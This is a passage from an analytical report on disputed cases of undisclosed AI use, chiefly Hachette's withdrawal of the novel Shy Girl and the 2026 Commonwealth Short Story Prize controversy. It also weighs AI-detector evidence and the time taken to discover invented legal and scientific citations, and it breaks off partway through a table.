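McIlroy wrote that two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, confirmed the finding, but he gave no figures for them. The Times also ran passages through several tools, and reported gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and an overreliance on groups of three. Foster objects in *Tried by Algorithm* that such tools all look for the same patterns, so their agreement may only reflect a shared flaw. Foster is partly right, because the detectors could all misjudge the same kind of human prose, but agreement between separate companies' detectors makes it unlikely that a quirk of Pangram's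 explains the result.

Hachette's own review adds the least, because the company did not publish its method or results. Its spokeswoman said only that the decision followed a lengthy and thorough analysis. Foster says, without giving a source, that Hachette used three detectors, and the list is almost the same as the three McIlroy used.

### Ballard's account

Ballard answered the YouTube critique in a now-deleted comment that The Daily Dot reproduced. She wrote that she could not afford a professional editor and was working on a broken laptop when someone in her writing group offered to help. By her account, this person edited and formatted the book, changed a lot of the wording and encouraged her to be more poetic. She wrote that she "did not use AI to write this book" and had only later realised that the editor "may have run parts of it through an AI tool". She blamed herself for not checking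 the final text carefully.

She wrote that the accusations began after the same person worked on a novella, which she has withdrawn, and on early versions of *Shy Girl*. She said nobody had accused her over her first novel, *Sugar*, which somebody else had edited. She also said that the formatting and editing faults in the video did not appear in Hachette's edition. As a Black woman in publishing, she said, she was attacked constantly. Lit Laugh Luv, which finds some of the evidence against her persuasive, reports that she received many racist and sexist comments that had nothing to do with AI.

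Late on 19 March, after Hachette had withdrawn the book, Ballard emailed the Times. She again denied using AI and said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, according to Alter's article, which Really Duck Soup (2026) reposted. McIlroy quotes her as writing that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". She told the Times that she could not explain exactly how the editing had happened because she was planning legal action, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

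University Observer's *Typing or prompting?* describes Ballard's account as shifting from denying any AI use to blaming a friend. The comment and the email both attribute any AI use to someone else, but some details differ. In the comment, a member of her writing group offered to help and "may have" used AI, while in the email, Ballard had hired an acquaintance who did use it. She has not publicly named the editor, so outsiders cannot ask for the editor's version.

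The dispute is narrower than the headlines suggested. Ballard accepts that an LLM may have altered the self-published text but denies using one herself. Commenters on Reddit doubted that an author could miss such extensive changes to her own style. The newsletter Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* argues that writers are responsible for the edits they accept, whoever made them. By that argument, she was careless even if her account is true, but that is a lesser charge than passing off a chatbot's novel as her own.

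### Records that could show who used the tool

Detectors and close readers both work from the finished text, which would be the same whether Ballard prompted a chatbot or her editor did. chandlerks suspects that an LLM wrote most of the prose but that Ballard devised the plot, because it takes turns a chatbot would be unlikely to invent. chandlerks admits that this is a guess and that Ballard may have used no AI at all.

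The most useful record would be the manuscript from before the editor received it. If the flagged passages are missing from that version but appear in the file the editor sent back, Ballard's account is probably true. If they are already there, the editor did not introduce them. Emails, tracked changes and both people's chatbot histories could provide further evidence. It is not known whether Hachette asked Ballard for any of these records, and some may no longer exist because of a broken laptop.

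Her other writing offers a weaker test. A low detector score for *Sugar* would make it less likely that the software wrongly flags her style, but it would not clear her, because an author can start using AI between two books. The chapter and short story she added for Hachette might be more revealing if the same acquaintance had no part in them, since a high score there would count against her explanation. But McIlroy says he removed this material before he had the book scanned.

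It also matters when Ballard realised what the editor might have done, because Hachette asks its authors to disclose AI use and to attest that their work is original. If she knew before signing, she had something to disclose, but she could have signed in good faith if she learned of it only when the accusations spread. She gave no date in her comment.

### Acquisition and editing

Hachette had at least three chances to ask about AI before its edition went on sale in Britain: when it bought the book, when it edited it, and when one of its imprints sold the American rights to another. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody there had seen the accusations, because publishers buy self-published novels largely for the online chatter about them. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence of what Hachette's staff had read.

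The cover also gave Hachette reason to look closely at the book. Ballard had used a painting by the artist Whyn Lewis on her original cover without permission, and Lewis asked her to take the book off sale. Hachette commissioned new artwork. The dispute proves nothing about the prose, but it might have led Hachette to ask where the rest of the book came from.

Commercial pressure is one possible explanation for why it apparently did not. Counter Craft says that a publisher that buys a self-published success wants its own edition out while demand lasts, and that American publishers rarely do much editing on a book already in print. SHuSH compares large publishers that buy whatever is already selling to "dumb pipes" that add no judgement of their own.

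Someone at Hachette did edit the text. Areen Ali, the editor who bought the novel, spoke in The Bookseller of "refining" it with Ballard. McIlroy borrowed the scarce self-published edition through a library, compared it with the British one and found copy edits. But copy editors correct sentences one at a time, and a simile that seems harmless on its own becomes suspicious only after many others like it. An editor would also have needed to think of AI, and Hachette's process relied on authors to raise it.

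### Why Hachette acted in March

By 18 March the video had been online for two months, and Pangram's score for nearly as long. Hachette withdrew the book within a day of hearing from the Times. Foster doubts that anyone could do a thorough review in 24 hours.

Hachette may have started its review before the Times called. Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, quotes the company as saying that Orbit decided to cancel "prior to article", but that would also be true of a decision made on the day between the newspaper's call and its article. Hachette has given no start date for the review, and it was still selling the British edition when the Times called. The call most likely determined at least the timing of the cancellation. Silence had done Hachette little harm while the accusers were anonymous readers and a YouTuber, but it would have done much more once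 a national newspaper reported that the publisher had seen the evidence and gone ahead with the book.

The publishing researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' AI use tend to reflect a market position more than a purely ethical principle, and that Hachette became concerned after readers and reviewers pushed back. Wall suggests that copyright was also a factor, because US law requires a human author. The law is less of an obstacle than that implies, since under the US Copyright Office guidance quoted by chandlerks, copyright covers a human author's original expression even when the work also includes AI-generated material.

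### A verdict without a hearing

McIlroy wrote that Hachette "threw Ballard under the bus" by cancelling the book before she had a chance to defend herself. He would have preferred the publisher to release it with a clear notice and let readers judge. He had not contacted Ballard either, explaining that he could reach her only through Hachette, which would have alerted the company to the story. Ballard told The Drey Dossier that she first heard from the Times on 19 March.

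The Drey Dossier compares her treatment with McIlroy's own experience in 2024. The distributor Ingram pulled his book about AI in publishing after its filters flagged the text. He complained on LinkedIn, an Ingram executive offered to help within hours, and the book was back on sale by the following Monday. The cases differ in substance, since McIlroy said AI had touched about one percent of his book, but they show how much an author's contacts can matter when a company has no dependable way to hear an appeal.

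Unlike a court, Hachette did not have to work out who had used a chatbot. Ballard had already conceded publicly that her editor might have used one, which gave Hachette grounds to doubt that the text was original. Most of the harm to her came from what the public inferred. Wall notes that a withdrawal looks like confirmation of guilt even when it reflects only doubt, and Hachette did nothing to correct that impression.

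### Changes since the withdrawal

Literary agents concluded that authors and publishers need to talk about AI sooner. Jennifer Weltz, who runs a New York agency, told Publishers Weekly that poor communication and transparency had been "the downfall here". Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, wanted everyone involved, including publishers, to be open about the tools they use.

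Contracts are changing too, though unevenly. Alter reported in March that many publishers did not explicitly ban AI and relied on old clauses requiring "original" work. John Degen, a reader who commented on the SHuSH article, wrote that author contracts increasingly include explicit warranties against AI-written text. Foster points out that such a clause can leave a gap, because it covers what the author did, while a freelance editor may have used AI without saying so. The "human authored" logos that writers' organisations in Britain and the United States now offer for book covers have the same weakness, since an author could certify a book in good faith and still be wrong. The British scheme began on 11 March, eight days before the withdrawal.

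The case may also discourage authors from disclosing AI use. McIlroy now thinks it is a bad idea for authors to disclose even one AI-written sentence, because a publisher will probably cancel or refuse the book. He expects publishers to turn to detectors, and recommends using at least three and remembering that all of them could be wrong. The novelist Andrea Bartz, in a Times essay excerpted by Currier (2026), argued that most readers want disclosure. If both are right, authors will have a strong reason to hide AI use that most readers want disclosed.

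Hachette's chief executive, David Shelley, said at a book trade event in June that the company did not want a "culture of suspicion or disbelief in authors", according to the writing-software company Writeo. An essay in Fortune (2026) the following month complained of a double standard because HarperCollins produces audiobooks with synthetic voices and Simon & Schuster's Dutch group is testing AI translation of novels, while authors such as Ballard face scrutiny.

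Ballard has taken down her social media accounts. In June 2026, Wikipedia's article still reported only that she had said she would take legal action against the editor.

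## The disputed winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize goes each year to unpublished fiction by writers from the Commonwealth's 56 member states. In May 2026, readers accused the Caribbean regional winner, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of using AI. Other readers had made a similar accusation against Mia Ballard over her novel *Shy Girl*, which Hachette withdrew. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the winners' drafts, concluded that none of the writers had used AI, and gave Nazir the overall prize. Nobody has explained why the AI detector Pangram, which rarely flags human prose, classified his whole story as AI-generated.

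### From publication to the overall prize

Writers entered 7,806 stories in 2026. According to The Free Press (2026), judges cut them to 200, then 25, then five, one for each region. Nazir's story, "The Serpent in the Grove", is about a poor farmer in Trinidad who plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well. *Granta*, a British literary magazine that had published the regional winners online since 2012, posted the story on its website on 12 May.

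Six days later Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted on Bluesky that "a 100% AI generated story" seemed to have won, as Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts. The AI researcher Nabeel Qureshi made the same allegation on X that day. Pangram scored the story at 100 percent, and readers began running the other winners through it. Newswav (2026), reposting a report from The Independent, says that Pangram classed the story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as fully AI-generated and the one by Sharon Aruparayil of India as partly so. UnHerd reported the three scores as 100, 100 and 92 percent. *Granta* then added a notice about the speculation to all five winning stories, including the two that nobody had accused of being AI-generated.

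The Foundation at first relied on the writers' word. On 19 May its director-general, Razmi Farook, wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI and that the Foundation had "confirmed this". She explained in The Atlantic's *The 'Granta' AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026) that staff had asked the winners again and received the same answer. After a fuller review, Farook announced on 22 June in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

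*Granta* had already ended the partnership by then. AInauten's *Granta stops publishing short story award winners over AI controversy* reports that the magazine was giving up outside partnerships in which it did not control the editorial process. This decision did not settle whether Nazir had used AI. On 30 June, the Foundation named him the overall winner, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

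### What readers saw in the story

The story opens with a grove that hums at noon. The narrator says the sound is neither the bees nor the scrape of a blade on vines, then calls it a "belly sound" from the earth. James O'Sullivan, who writes about computers and literature, considers this kind of negation before a revelation one of the most reliable patterns in the writing of current LLMs. He also pointed to aphorisms that sound profound but mean little. But he acknowledged that Nazir may have written the story himself, since formulaic fiction has won prizes before.

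Other supposed signs were weaker. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in the story's 3,385 words, roughly one every 120 words, and asked how many would be too many. Answering that would require counting the dashes in comparable stories written by people. The Jamaican novelist Marlon James told readers to "Forget AI for a second" and mocked a line in which a girl "smiled like sunrise over a sink". A poor simile is stronger evidence of the judges' poor taste than of AI use.

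Critics also pointed to Nazir's praise of AI on LinkedIn, his artificial-looking portrait and his limited online presence. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn't Actually the AI* notes that an UnHerd writer speculated that some of the winners were bots. WIRED then found a 2018 newspaper article with a photograph of Nazir holding his book of poems. A thin online record is normal for winners of this prize, which is free to enter, anonymously judged and often won by beginners. Kevin Jared Hosein, the Caribbean regional winner in 2015, said Nazir had admitted that AI modified the portrait, and asked why someone willing to mislead the Foundation about that would stop there. But many people who would retouch a photograph would not submit a chatbot's story as their own.

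Nazir denied the allegation. He wrote on LinkedIn that detectors are "completely unreliable" and produce false positives on polished human prose. That overstates their weakness, but the detectors did disagree about his story. Pangram and Grammarly rated it 100 percent AI-generated, while GPTZero classed it as entirely human and QuillBot put the likelihood of machine authorship at zero. In the comparison by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram was more accurate than GPTZero, so their results deserve different weight. How far to trust Pangram's score depends on how often it misclassifies stories like Nazir's.

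### Granta's question to Claude

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few unusually specific passages, including one about farming an acre of land, might be a human core that AI had elaborated. Rausing wrote that, apart from human hunches, AI was the most efficient tool for finding AI-generated text, but acknowledged that its judgement might reflect its own bias.

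Her claim may hold for trained detectors, whose errors testers can measure on texts of known origin. Unpublished's *The Real Scandal Isn't That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* objected that *Granta* had quoted Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, like an expert. Claude has no record of what chatbots have written for other people. It can write a fluent critique of a story whether a person or an AI wrote it, and its "almost certainly" had no known error rate.

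*Granta* could have roughly measured Claude's error rate by asking it the same question about the pre-ChatGPT winners on the magazine's website and about stories known to be written by a chatbot. Instead, Rausing reported one answer about one story that was already under suspicion. James O'Sullivan's *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?* soon made that answer sound more authoritative than it was by attributing Claude's words to "an internal review by Granta".

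### Vara's check of earlier winners

Vauhini Vara, who wrote the article in The Atlantic, made this kind of comparison by running the regional winners from all fifteen years of the prize through Pangram. It flagged four, three of them from 2026. A Pangram researcher quoted by Scroll.in said that no story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written, so the fourth must be from 2025.

The older winners work as a control group. The prize has one winner for each of five regions, so there are about 65 winning stories from 2012 to 2024, and the 55 or so up to 2022 came out before ChatGPT. Those stories came from the same parts of the world and were mostly the same kind of reflective literary fiction. If Pangram regularly mistook such writing for an LLM's, it should have flagged several of them.

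Pangram flagged none of the 65 stories, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 4.5 percent. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least three of five human-written stories about 1 time in 1,200, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the 2026 results as a group. It would wrongly flag a single human-written story about 1 time in 22. The check is therefore stronger evidence that AI had a part in some of the winning stories than that it had a part in Nazir's.

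Only 13 of the 65 older stories were Caribbean. Pangram flagged none of them, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate as high as 21 percent for Caribbean fiction. The average error rate may also be a poor guide for a writer with an unusual style or working method. People now read a lot of chatbot prose and may pick up its habits, which nobody could have done in 2015. The older stories had also been online for years, so if Pangram's developers used any of them as examples of human writing, its perfect record on them would overstate its accuracy.

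In October, Vara applied the same reasoning to the Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denies using AI. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), The Atlantic defended Vara's article by pointing out that all 25 previous winners had scored 100 percent human. A detector that wrongly flagged up to 11 percent of human-written stories could still produce that result.

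### What drafts can prove

In earlier scandals, authors had quickly conceded that AI was involved in some way. Newser's *The Latest AI Writing Controversy Is Different* (2026) summarises Vara's worry that writers may have found an "enforcement loophole", because detectors can be wrong and writers can deny using AI. An honest writer would also deny it, so a denial does little to show whether someone used AI. Records of how the writer worked are more useful.

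The Foundation interviewed all five winners about their creative process and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) also lists outlines. The table compares what a detector and a set of drafts would probably show for four ways of producing a story.

| How the story was made | Detector result | Draft record |
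|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it unaided | Human, unless the detector errs | Grows gradually, with many changes |
| A person wrote it and an LLM rewrote the prose | Often AI | Grows gradually, then changes throughout at once |
| An LLM wrote it and a person pasted it in | AI, unless the detector errs | Appears all at once |
| An LLM wrote it and a person retyped and revised it over weeks | Often AI, less so after heavy revision | Grows gradually, with many changes |

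The first and last of these leave similar drafts, so only the detector might distinguish them. The second and third can get the same detector score, and only the drafts would show how much the person contributed. A high score with convincing drafts therefore means either that the detector was wrong or that someone reworked AI text by hand. The Foundation had the drafts and could question the writers, and concluded that they had not used AI. Outsiders cannot check this because the Foundation did not publish the records. Aruparayil told The Atlantic that she had saved several time-stamped drafts but declined to share them.

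Nazir's working method makes his drafts harder to interpret. He told The Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and edits little by keyboard. Dictated text can arrive in long blocks, which might look like pasting in another writer's file, and light editing leaves fewer versions to compare. Audio recordings would be better evidence if he kept any. Some dictation programs also tidy up sentences, so a writer could produce machine-altered prose without thinking of it as AI use, though there is no evidence that this happened to Nazir.

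Some records are also better evidence than others, because a writer can change the date on a file on their own computer more easily than the revision history that an online service keeps. Interviews can expose someone who does not know their own text. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at the University of Texas Medical Branch, noticed while judging case reports that some medical residents presented less well than they had written. But people may also do badly in an interview because they are nervous, and someone who has studied an AI draft may do well.

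The Caine Prize published more evidence from its own review than the Foundation had. According to its *Press* page, an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and the magazine that first published the story supplied documents showing how it had developed between April and June 2025. On 11 November the trustees confirmed the award and said they had found "no evidence" that generative AI had produced the story. The Foundation had made a stronger claim, that its winners had not used AI.

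### The Foundation's reasons for refusing detectors

Farook gave two reasons for not using detectors. The first was consent, since the prize is for unpublished work and the Foundation did not want to feed writers' stories into an AI tool. This is a good reason not to scan all 7,806 entries without writers' permission, but a weaker one for not using detectors in the review, because *Granta* had already published the five stories and strangers had already scanned them.

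Publishing a story does not imply consent to an AI check, though. The Gambian writer Kejera, who was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, objected in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that the past winners had not expressly agreed to Vara's check. A prize can solve this by asking writers for consent. From 2027 the Caine Prize will require a writer's consent before any detector scan, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). A finalist who refuses may still attract suspicion.

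The second reason was that detectors make mistakes. Farook wrote in May that until something more reliable exists, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". But drafts and interviews can also mislead, and in June Farook conceded that detectors can be useful indicators. The Foundation could have used Pangram's results to guide its questioning, for example by tracing the passages most like an LLM's back to their earliest drafts. It has since begun discussing with other organisations how literary prizes should use detectors.

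### Whose prose attracts suspicion

Several Caribbean and African writers and critics saw a wider unfairness in the affair, though they made different arguments. One was about style. O'Sullivan warned that if a detector's score and a Bluesky post are enough to denounce someone, the people harmed will be those whose prose happens to resemble an LLM's. A Caribbean writer for Global Voices suggested that this includes people writing in a second language and people with a flowery style, and pointed to the long, winding way Caribbean people tell a story.

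Kejera says detectors are biased against "non-standard" English, citing the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. NPR points out that the study predates Pangram, and that most research on Pangram has found no false positives on non-native English writing. Vara's control group is also evidence against a general bias in Pangram, but it cannot rule out a mistake about one writer.

Another argument is that even a fair detector does harm if people mostly use it on writers they already doubt. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reported a debate on social media about whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that "it is racism". Vara avoided this objection by checking every past winner, but she did so after suspicion had fallen on a particular story. In the Caine case, her article also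 cited stereotypes about African life "common among outsiders" as a sign of AI, though African writers can use stereotypes too.

The critic Lina Abushouk blamed the literary establishment. She argued that prize juries reward a fixed idea of authentic postcolonial prose, full of landscape, labour and poverty, which an LLM can reproduce because so many published texts already contain it. She saw Nazir's win as evidence less of whether he used AI than of what judges expect from the Caribbean. Her argument is hard to reconcile with Vara's results, because if the winning formula alone triggered Pangram, Pangram should have flagged earlier winners too.

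Kejera tested the charge that the winners were formulaic by rereading every winning story since 2012. He found shared habits, such as little plot, reflective characters and an early statement of what the story is about. He attributed the last of these to first readers having to get through hundreds of entries quickly. But he also found Kafka's influence, a story told backwards and a science-fiction dystopia, and concluded that the winners could hardly be called formulaic.

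Some of Nazir's harshest critics were also Caribbean. Hosein thought Nazir's metaphors served neither the characters nor the story, and was angry that the Foundation stood by Nazir. The suspicion therefore did not come entirely from outsiders who misunderstood the prose.

The fear of being suspected of using AI also affects students. Global Voices describes a secondary school student in Trinidad whose school runs coursework through an AI checker. The checker flags her work as AI-written when it is too polished, so she adds deliberate mistakes and loses marks for them.

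## Who made the discoveries, and how long they took

Readers publicly accused Jamir Nazir of using AI six days after *Granta* published his story. Some invented references stayed in medical papers for up to three years before an audit found them. The table compares the discovery lag in eleven cases, or groups of cases, counted in days from the release of the work. A lawyer's complaint that a cited case does not seem to exist ends the lag only if it also alleges AI use.

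| Case | Trace | Who noticed first | Reason to look | Discovery lag | Official finding | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Invented cases | Opposing lawyers | Had to answer the brief | 85 days | Day 113 | Admitted, then found by the court |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | Invented cases | Opposing lawyers | Had to answer the motion | 9 days | None reported | Admitted |
| Judge Wingate's order | False parties and quotations, one invented case | The state's lawyers | The order bound their client | 8 days | Day 459, on appeal | Admitted |
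| Judge Neals's opinion | Invented quotations, misdescribed cases | Lawyers in this and another lawsuit | The opinion hurt their clients | At most 25 days | None; withdrawn on day 23 | Admitted |
| *Physica Scripta* paper | Button label | A volunteer | Hunts for flawed papers | Under a month | About a month | Admitted |
| Summer reading list | Invented books | Readers | Interest in the books | 2 days in Chicago, 5 in Philadelphia | Breach of the syndicator's policy, undated | Admitted |
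| Biomedical papers | Invented references | Researchers | Measuring the problem | No allegation against most single papers | None at the time of the audit | Suspected |
| ICML reviews | Planted phrases | Organisers | Enforcing their own ban | Under 49 days | Same day | Found by organisers |
| NeurIPS position papers | Detector scores | Organisers | Enforcing their own rule | Ended before review | Same day for 178 papers | Found by organisers |
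| *Shy Girl* | Style, detector scores | Readers | Disliked the prose | Weeks to about five months | None; withdrawn after 13 months | Suspected; the author denies using it |
| Commonwealth prize story | Style, detector scores | Readers | Interest in AI and in the prize | 6 days | Day 41: no AI use | Suspected; the author denies it |

### Who had a reason to check

Fabrications were found quickly when someone wanted to disprove them and could do so in minutes, as with the false parties in Judge Wingate's order and the invented novels on the summer reading list.

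Opposing lawyers have the best reason to look for fake citations, because finding one can win them the case and get them paid for the time they spent on the search. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended an attorney's case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

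Research papers have no such opponent checking their references. Someone reading a paper for its results gains little by looking up a source cited in passing, and reviewers have usually finished with the paper long before anyone relies on it. Researchers credited with work they never wrote have the strongest motive to check. Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to a paper he hadn't written because Google Scholar happened to alert him.

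A large readership speeds up discovery less than one might expect. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the reading list three days before the Chicago Sun-Times did, apparently without anyone complaining in public. Discovery took hours once a few people with an audience among book lovers had posted the Sun-Times page.

### Cases that do not fit

In several court cases the opponent could have checked but missed the invented material. The opposing lawyers in *Landberg* had little need to check, those in *Withers* had filed invented material of their own, and the wife in *Shahid v. Esaam* objected only after the trial judge had ruled.

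A Delaware federal court itself discovered authorities that AI had invented in a 2025 brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules and sanctioned two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

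With these exceptions, the rule applies only to opponents who intend to argue about a case and can look it up. Judges provide a second check in court, because a judge who intends to rely on a brief has to read the authorities it cites. A published paper gets no such check unless somebody tries to build on one of its references.

*Physica Scripta* is an exception in the other direction. No reader had a stake in the stray button label, yet the allegation came within weeks because Cabanac looks for such papers. Searching for a fixed phrase takes so little effort that one volunteer can do it out of curiosity.

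The two works of fiction attracted suspicion quickly because thousands of people read them and could object to the prose without looking anything up. No search could settle the accusations, though, and both remain in dispute.

### Three delays

After a work is released, it takes time to notice that something is wrong, to attribute it to AI, and to get an institution to act.

In *Mata* these took 14, 71 and 28 days, so attribution took longest. Attribution in court filings can now be very fast (two days at Sullivan & Cromwell), probably because lawyers and judges have learned to ask about AI as soon as they cannot trace a case.

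In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged that they had revised the brief with a generative AI tool and had not verified its citations. Their corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

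When lawyers admit AI use this quickly, the wait for a ruling can be the longest part of the process. In the Delaware federal case, at least ten months passed between the 2025 brief and the sanctions, which Law360 reported in November 2026. This is only one case and may not be typical.

Two judges quickly replaced or withdrew their own orders, but in both cases the slowest step was attributing the text to AI, which took about another 90 days. The appeals court's ruling on Wingate came later, but in an appeal against a different order.

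When a research paper contains a leftover chatbot phrase, attribution is immediate because the phrase points to a chatbot. The longest delay is waiting for the journal to act, and journals had corrected or retracted few of the papers in Alex Glynn's collection. When a paper contains invented references, noticing them takes longest, and journals have not yet begun to act on most of these papers.

ICML's organisers avoided most of the delay by planning the test. A match revealed both the fault and its cause at once, and they could delete the review themselves.

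In fiction, accusers suspect AI first and look for proof afterwards. Hachette took the longest to act, withdrawing *Shy Girl* at least eight months after readers first accused Ballard. The Commonwealth Foundation cleared its winners 35 days after the first public accusation. Outsiders still cannot tell whether AI had a part in Nazir's story or who used it on Ballard's book.

### The discoverers

Lawyers for an opposing or affected party noticed first in four of the eleven cases, readers in three, organisers in two, a volunteer in one and a team of researchers in one. No editor, reviewer or supervising lawyer noticed first during a routine check. This is partly because a brief that a colleague corrects before filing never becomes a case.

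Judges and editors sometimes notice undisclosed AI use first. The judges did in *Landberg*, and the editor of *Neurosurgical Review* became suspicious because so many commentaries arrived at once. Judges and editors have a larger role later, since only a court can sanction a lawyer and only a journal can retract a paper.

Journalists seldom found the original fault, but they widened several cases. They publicized the suspicion about Wingate's order, found more fabrications in the supplement that carried the reading list, and probably hastened Hachette's decision.

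In science, discovery depends heavily on a few volunteers. Court cases come with motivated readers, but the number of papers reported on PubPeer depends partly on how much free time people like Cabanac are willing to give.

### Nobody owned up first

None of the eleven cases began with a voluntary admission by the person who had used AI. Marco Buscaglia, who admitted it within hours of the reading list going viral, and Sullivan & Cromwell's partner came closest, but both spoke after others had found the errors. In smaller cases, the Colorado lawyer who spotted his own false citations kept quiet about them, and the romance novelist Lena McDonald explained herself after readers had shared the leftover sentence.

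Eleven cases are too few to measure how rare such admissions are. Even if one case in ten began with an admission, a random sample of eleven would contain none about 31 percent of the time (0.9^11). The sample is also not random, because a lawyer who promptly withdraws a bad brief rarely makes the news. Still, the lack of admissions in these cases fits with ICML's anonymous survey, in which many reviewers admitted to LLM use that the conference had never caught.

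### A comparison with workplace fraud

Fraud by employees against their employers is also concealed, and it has been measured better than undisclosed AI use. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys investigators about such cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 usable cases, each the largest that an investigator had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

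Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Confessions exposed 1 percent, so people rarely admit fraud before they are caught, either. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median was 24 months when the police told the employer and 14 months when the culprit confessed, though the latter is based on very few cases. Routine checks found fraud sooner, with medians of 8 months for reconciling accounts, 7 for automated transaction monitoring and 6 for surveillance.

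Reconciling accounts is the closest of these to an existence check, since both compare an entry with an independent record. The AI cases mostly surfaced much sooner, within three months. One reason is that outsiders could see the evidence. A court filing goes straight to an opponent, whereas a false invoice may sit in the files of the defrauded company. Fraudsters also usually try to hide what they did. Investigators found no attempt at concealment in only 11 percent of the fraud cases, while most of the AI users in the table seem not to have known that their text contained anything to hide.

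Colleagues play a far larger part in exposing fraud than in exposing undisclosed AI use. Employees supplied 55 percent of the fraud tips, so they exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds, but no colleague's tip started any of the eleven AI cases. Missing stock or an odd payment may look wrong to a co-worker, but someone drafting with a chatbot looks like anyone else typing, and many offices don't forbid it.

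The comparison has limits. A fraud usually continues for months, so its duration measures how long repeated acts went undetected, while a brief or a novel is released once. ACFE's figures come from investigators' largest cases, which may have lasted longer than ordinary ones. They also cover only finished investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible, so, like the table, they leave out undiscovered cases.

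### A comparison with retractions

Retraction records also show how long science takes to withdraw bad papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 41 days at IEEE, the engineering society, 558 days at Elsevier, 643 at Springer Nature and 1,568, or more than four years, at PLoS. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months in that field, and retractions for misconduct took longer than those for data errors.

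The *Physica Scripta* decision was quick by these standards, taking about a month. The six retractions among Glynn's 500 examples were also quick, with a median of 50 days, but that median covers only retractions that had already happened, and slower ones may follow. The publishers' medians are hard to compare because almost all of IEEE's retractions are conference papers, and most of its notices give little or no reason.

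Time since publication also includes both the wait for someone to notice a problem and the wait for the journal to act. Shivantha, Au and colleagues measured the second wait in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025). Between November 2017 and April 2024 they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data they thought untrustworthy. By the end, 263 had received a decision. The estimated median wait, allowing for papers still pending, was 38 months, and 13 percent got a decision within a year. In 2023 a committee of the British parliament had recommended two months for a decision.

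Judging by the decisions, the complaints were mostly sound. Of the 263 decided papers, 227 were retracted or received a formal expression of concern. The delay is therefore little indication of how strong the evidence was. Shivantha and colleagues blame the process, which sets no deadlines and asks the authors' own institutions to investigate.

These waits are probably longer than an AI complaint needs. Judging whether someone fabricated a clinical trial can require patient records and a cooperative hospital, while an editor can search for a cited paper in minutes. The *International Dental Journal* corrected the false reference about two months after Cabanac reported it. But journals don't always act, even when the check is easy. An editor could confirm the chatbot phrases in Glynn's examples by opening the article, yet journals took no action on most of them, though some may not have been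 reported.

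## What the discovered cases leave out

Charlotin's register, Glynn's collection of chatbot phrases and the eleven cases compared above include only AI use that somebody found. Uses that nobody has found may contain fewer mistakes, involve different people and take longer to discover. A count of known cases does not show how many undiscovered ones there are.

### Four steps to a known case

Someone has to use AI without saying so, the use has to leave a trace, a person who recognises the trace has to look at the work, and that person's finding has to reach a public record. If a field has N hidden uses, the expected number of known cases is

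K = N × t × c × r,

where t is the probability that a use leaves a trace, c is the probability that someone then checks and finds it, and r is the probability that the finding becomes public.

A made-up example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose lawyers hide 10,000 uses of AI, researchers hide another 10,000, and one use in ten leaves a trace. Suppose also that lawyers and judges find half of the traces in court filings, but readers find only 4 percent of those in journal articles.

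| | Court filings | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses that leave a trace | 10%, or 1,000 | 10%, or 1,000 |
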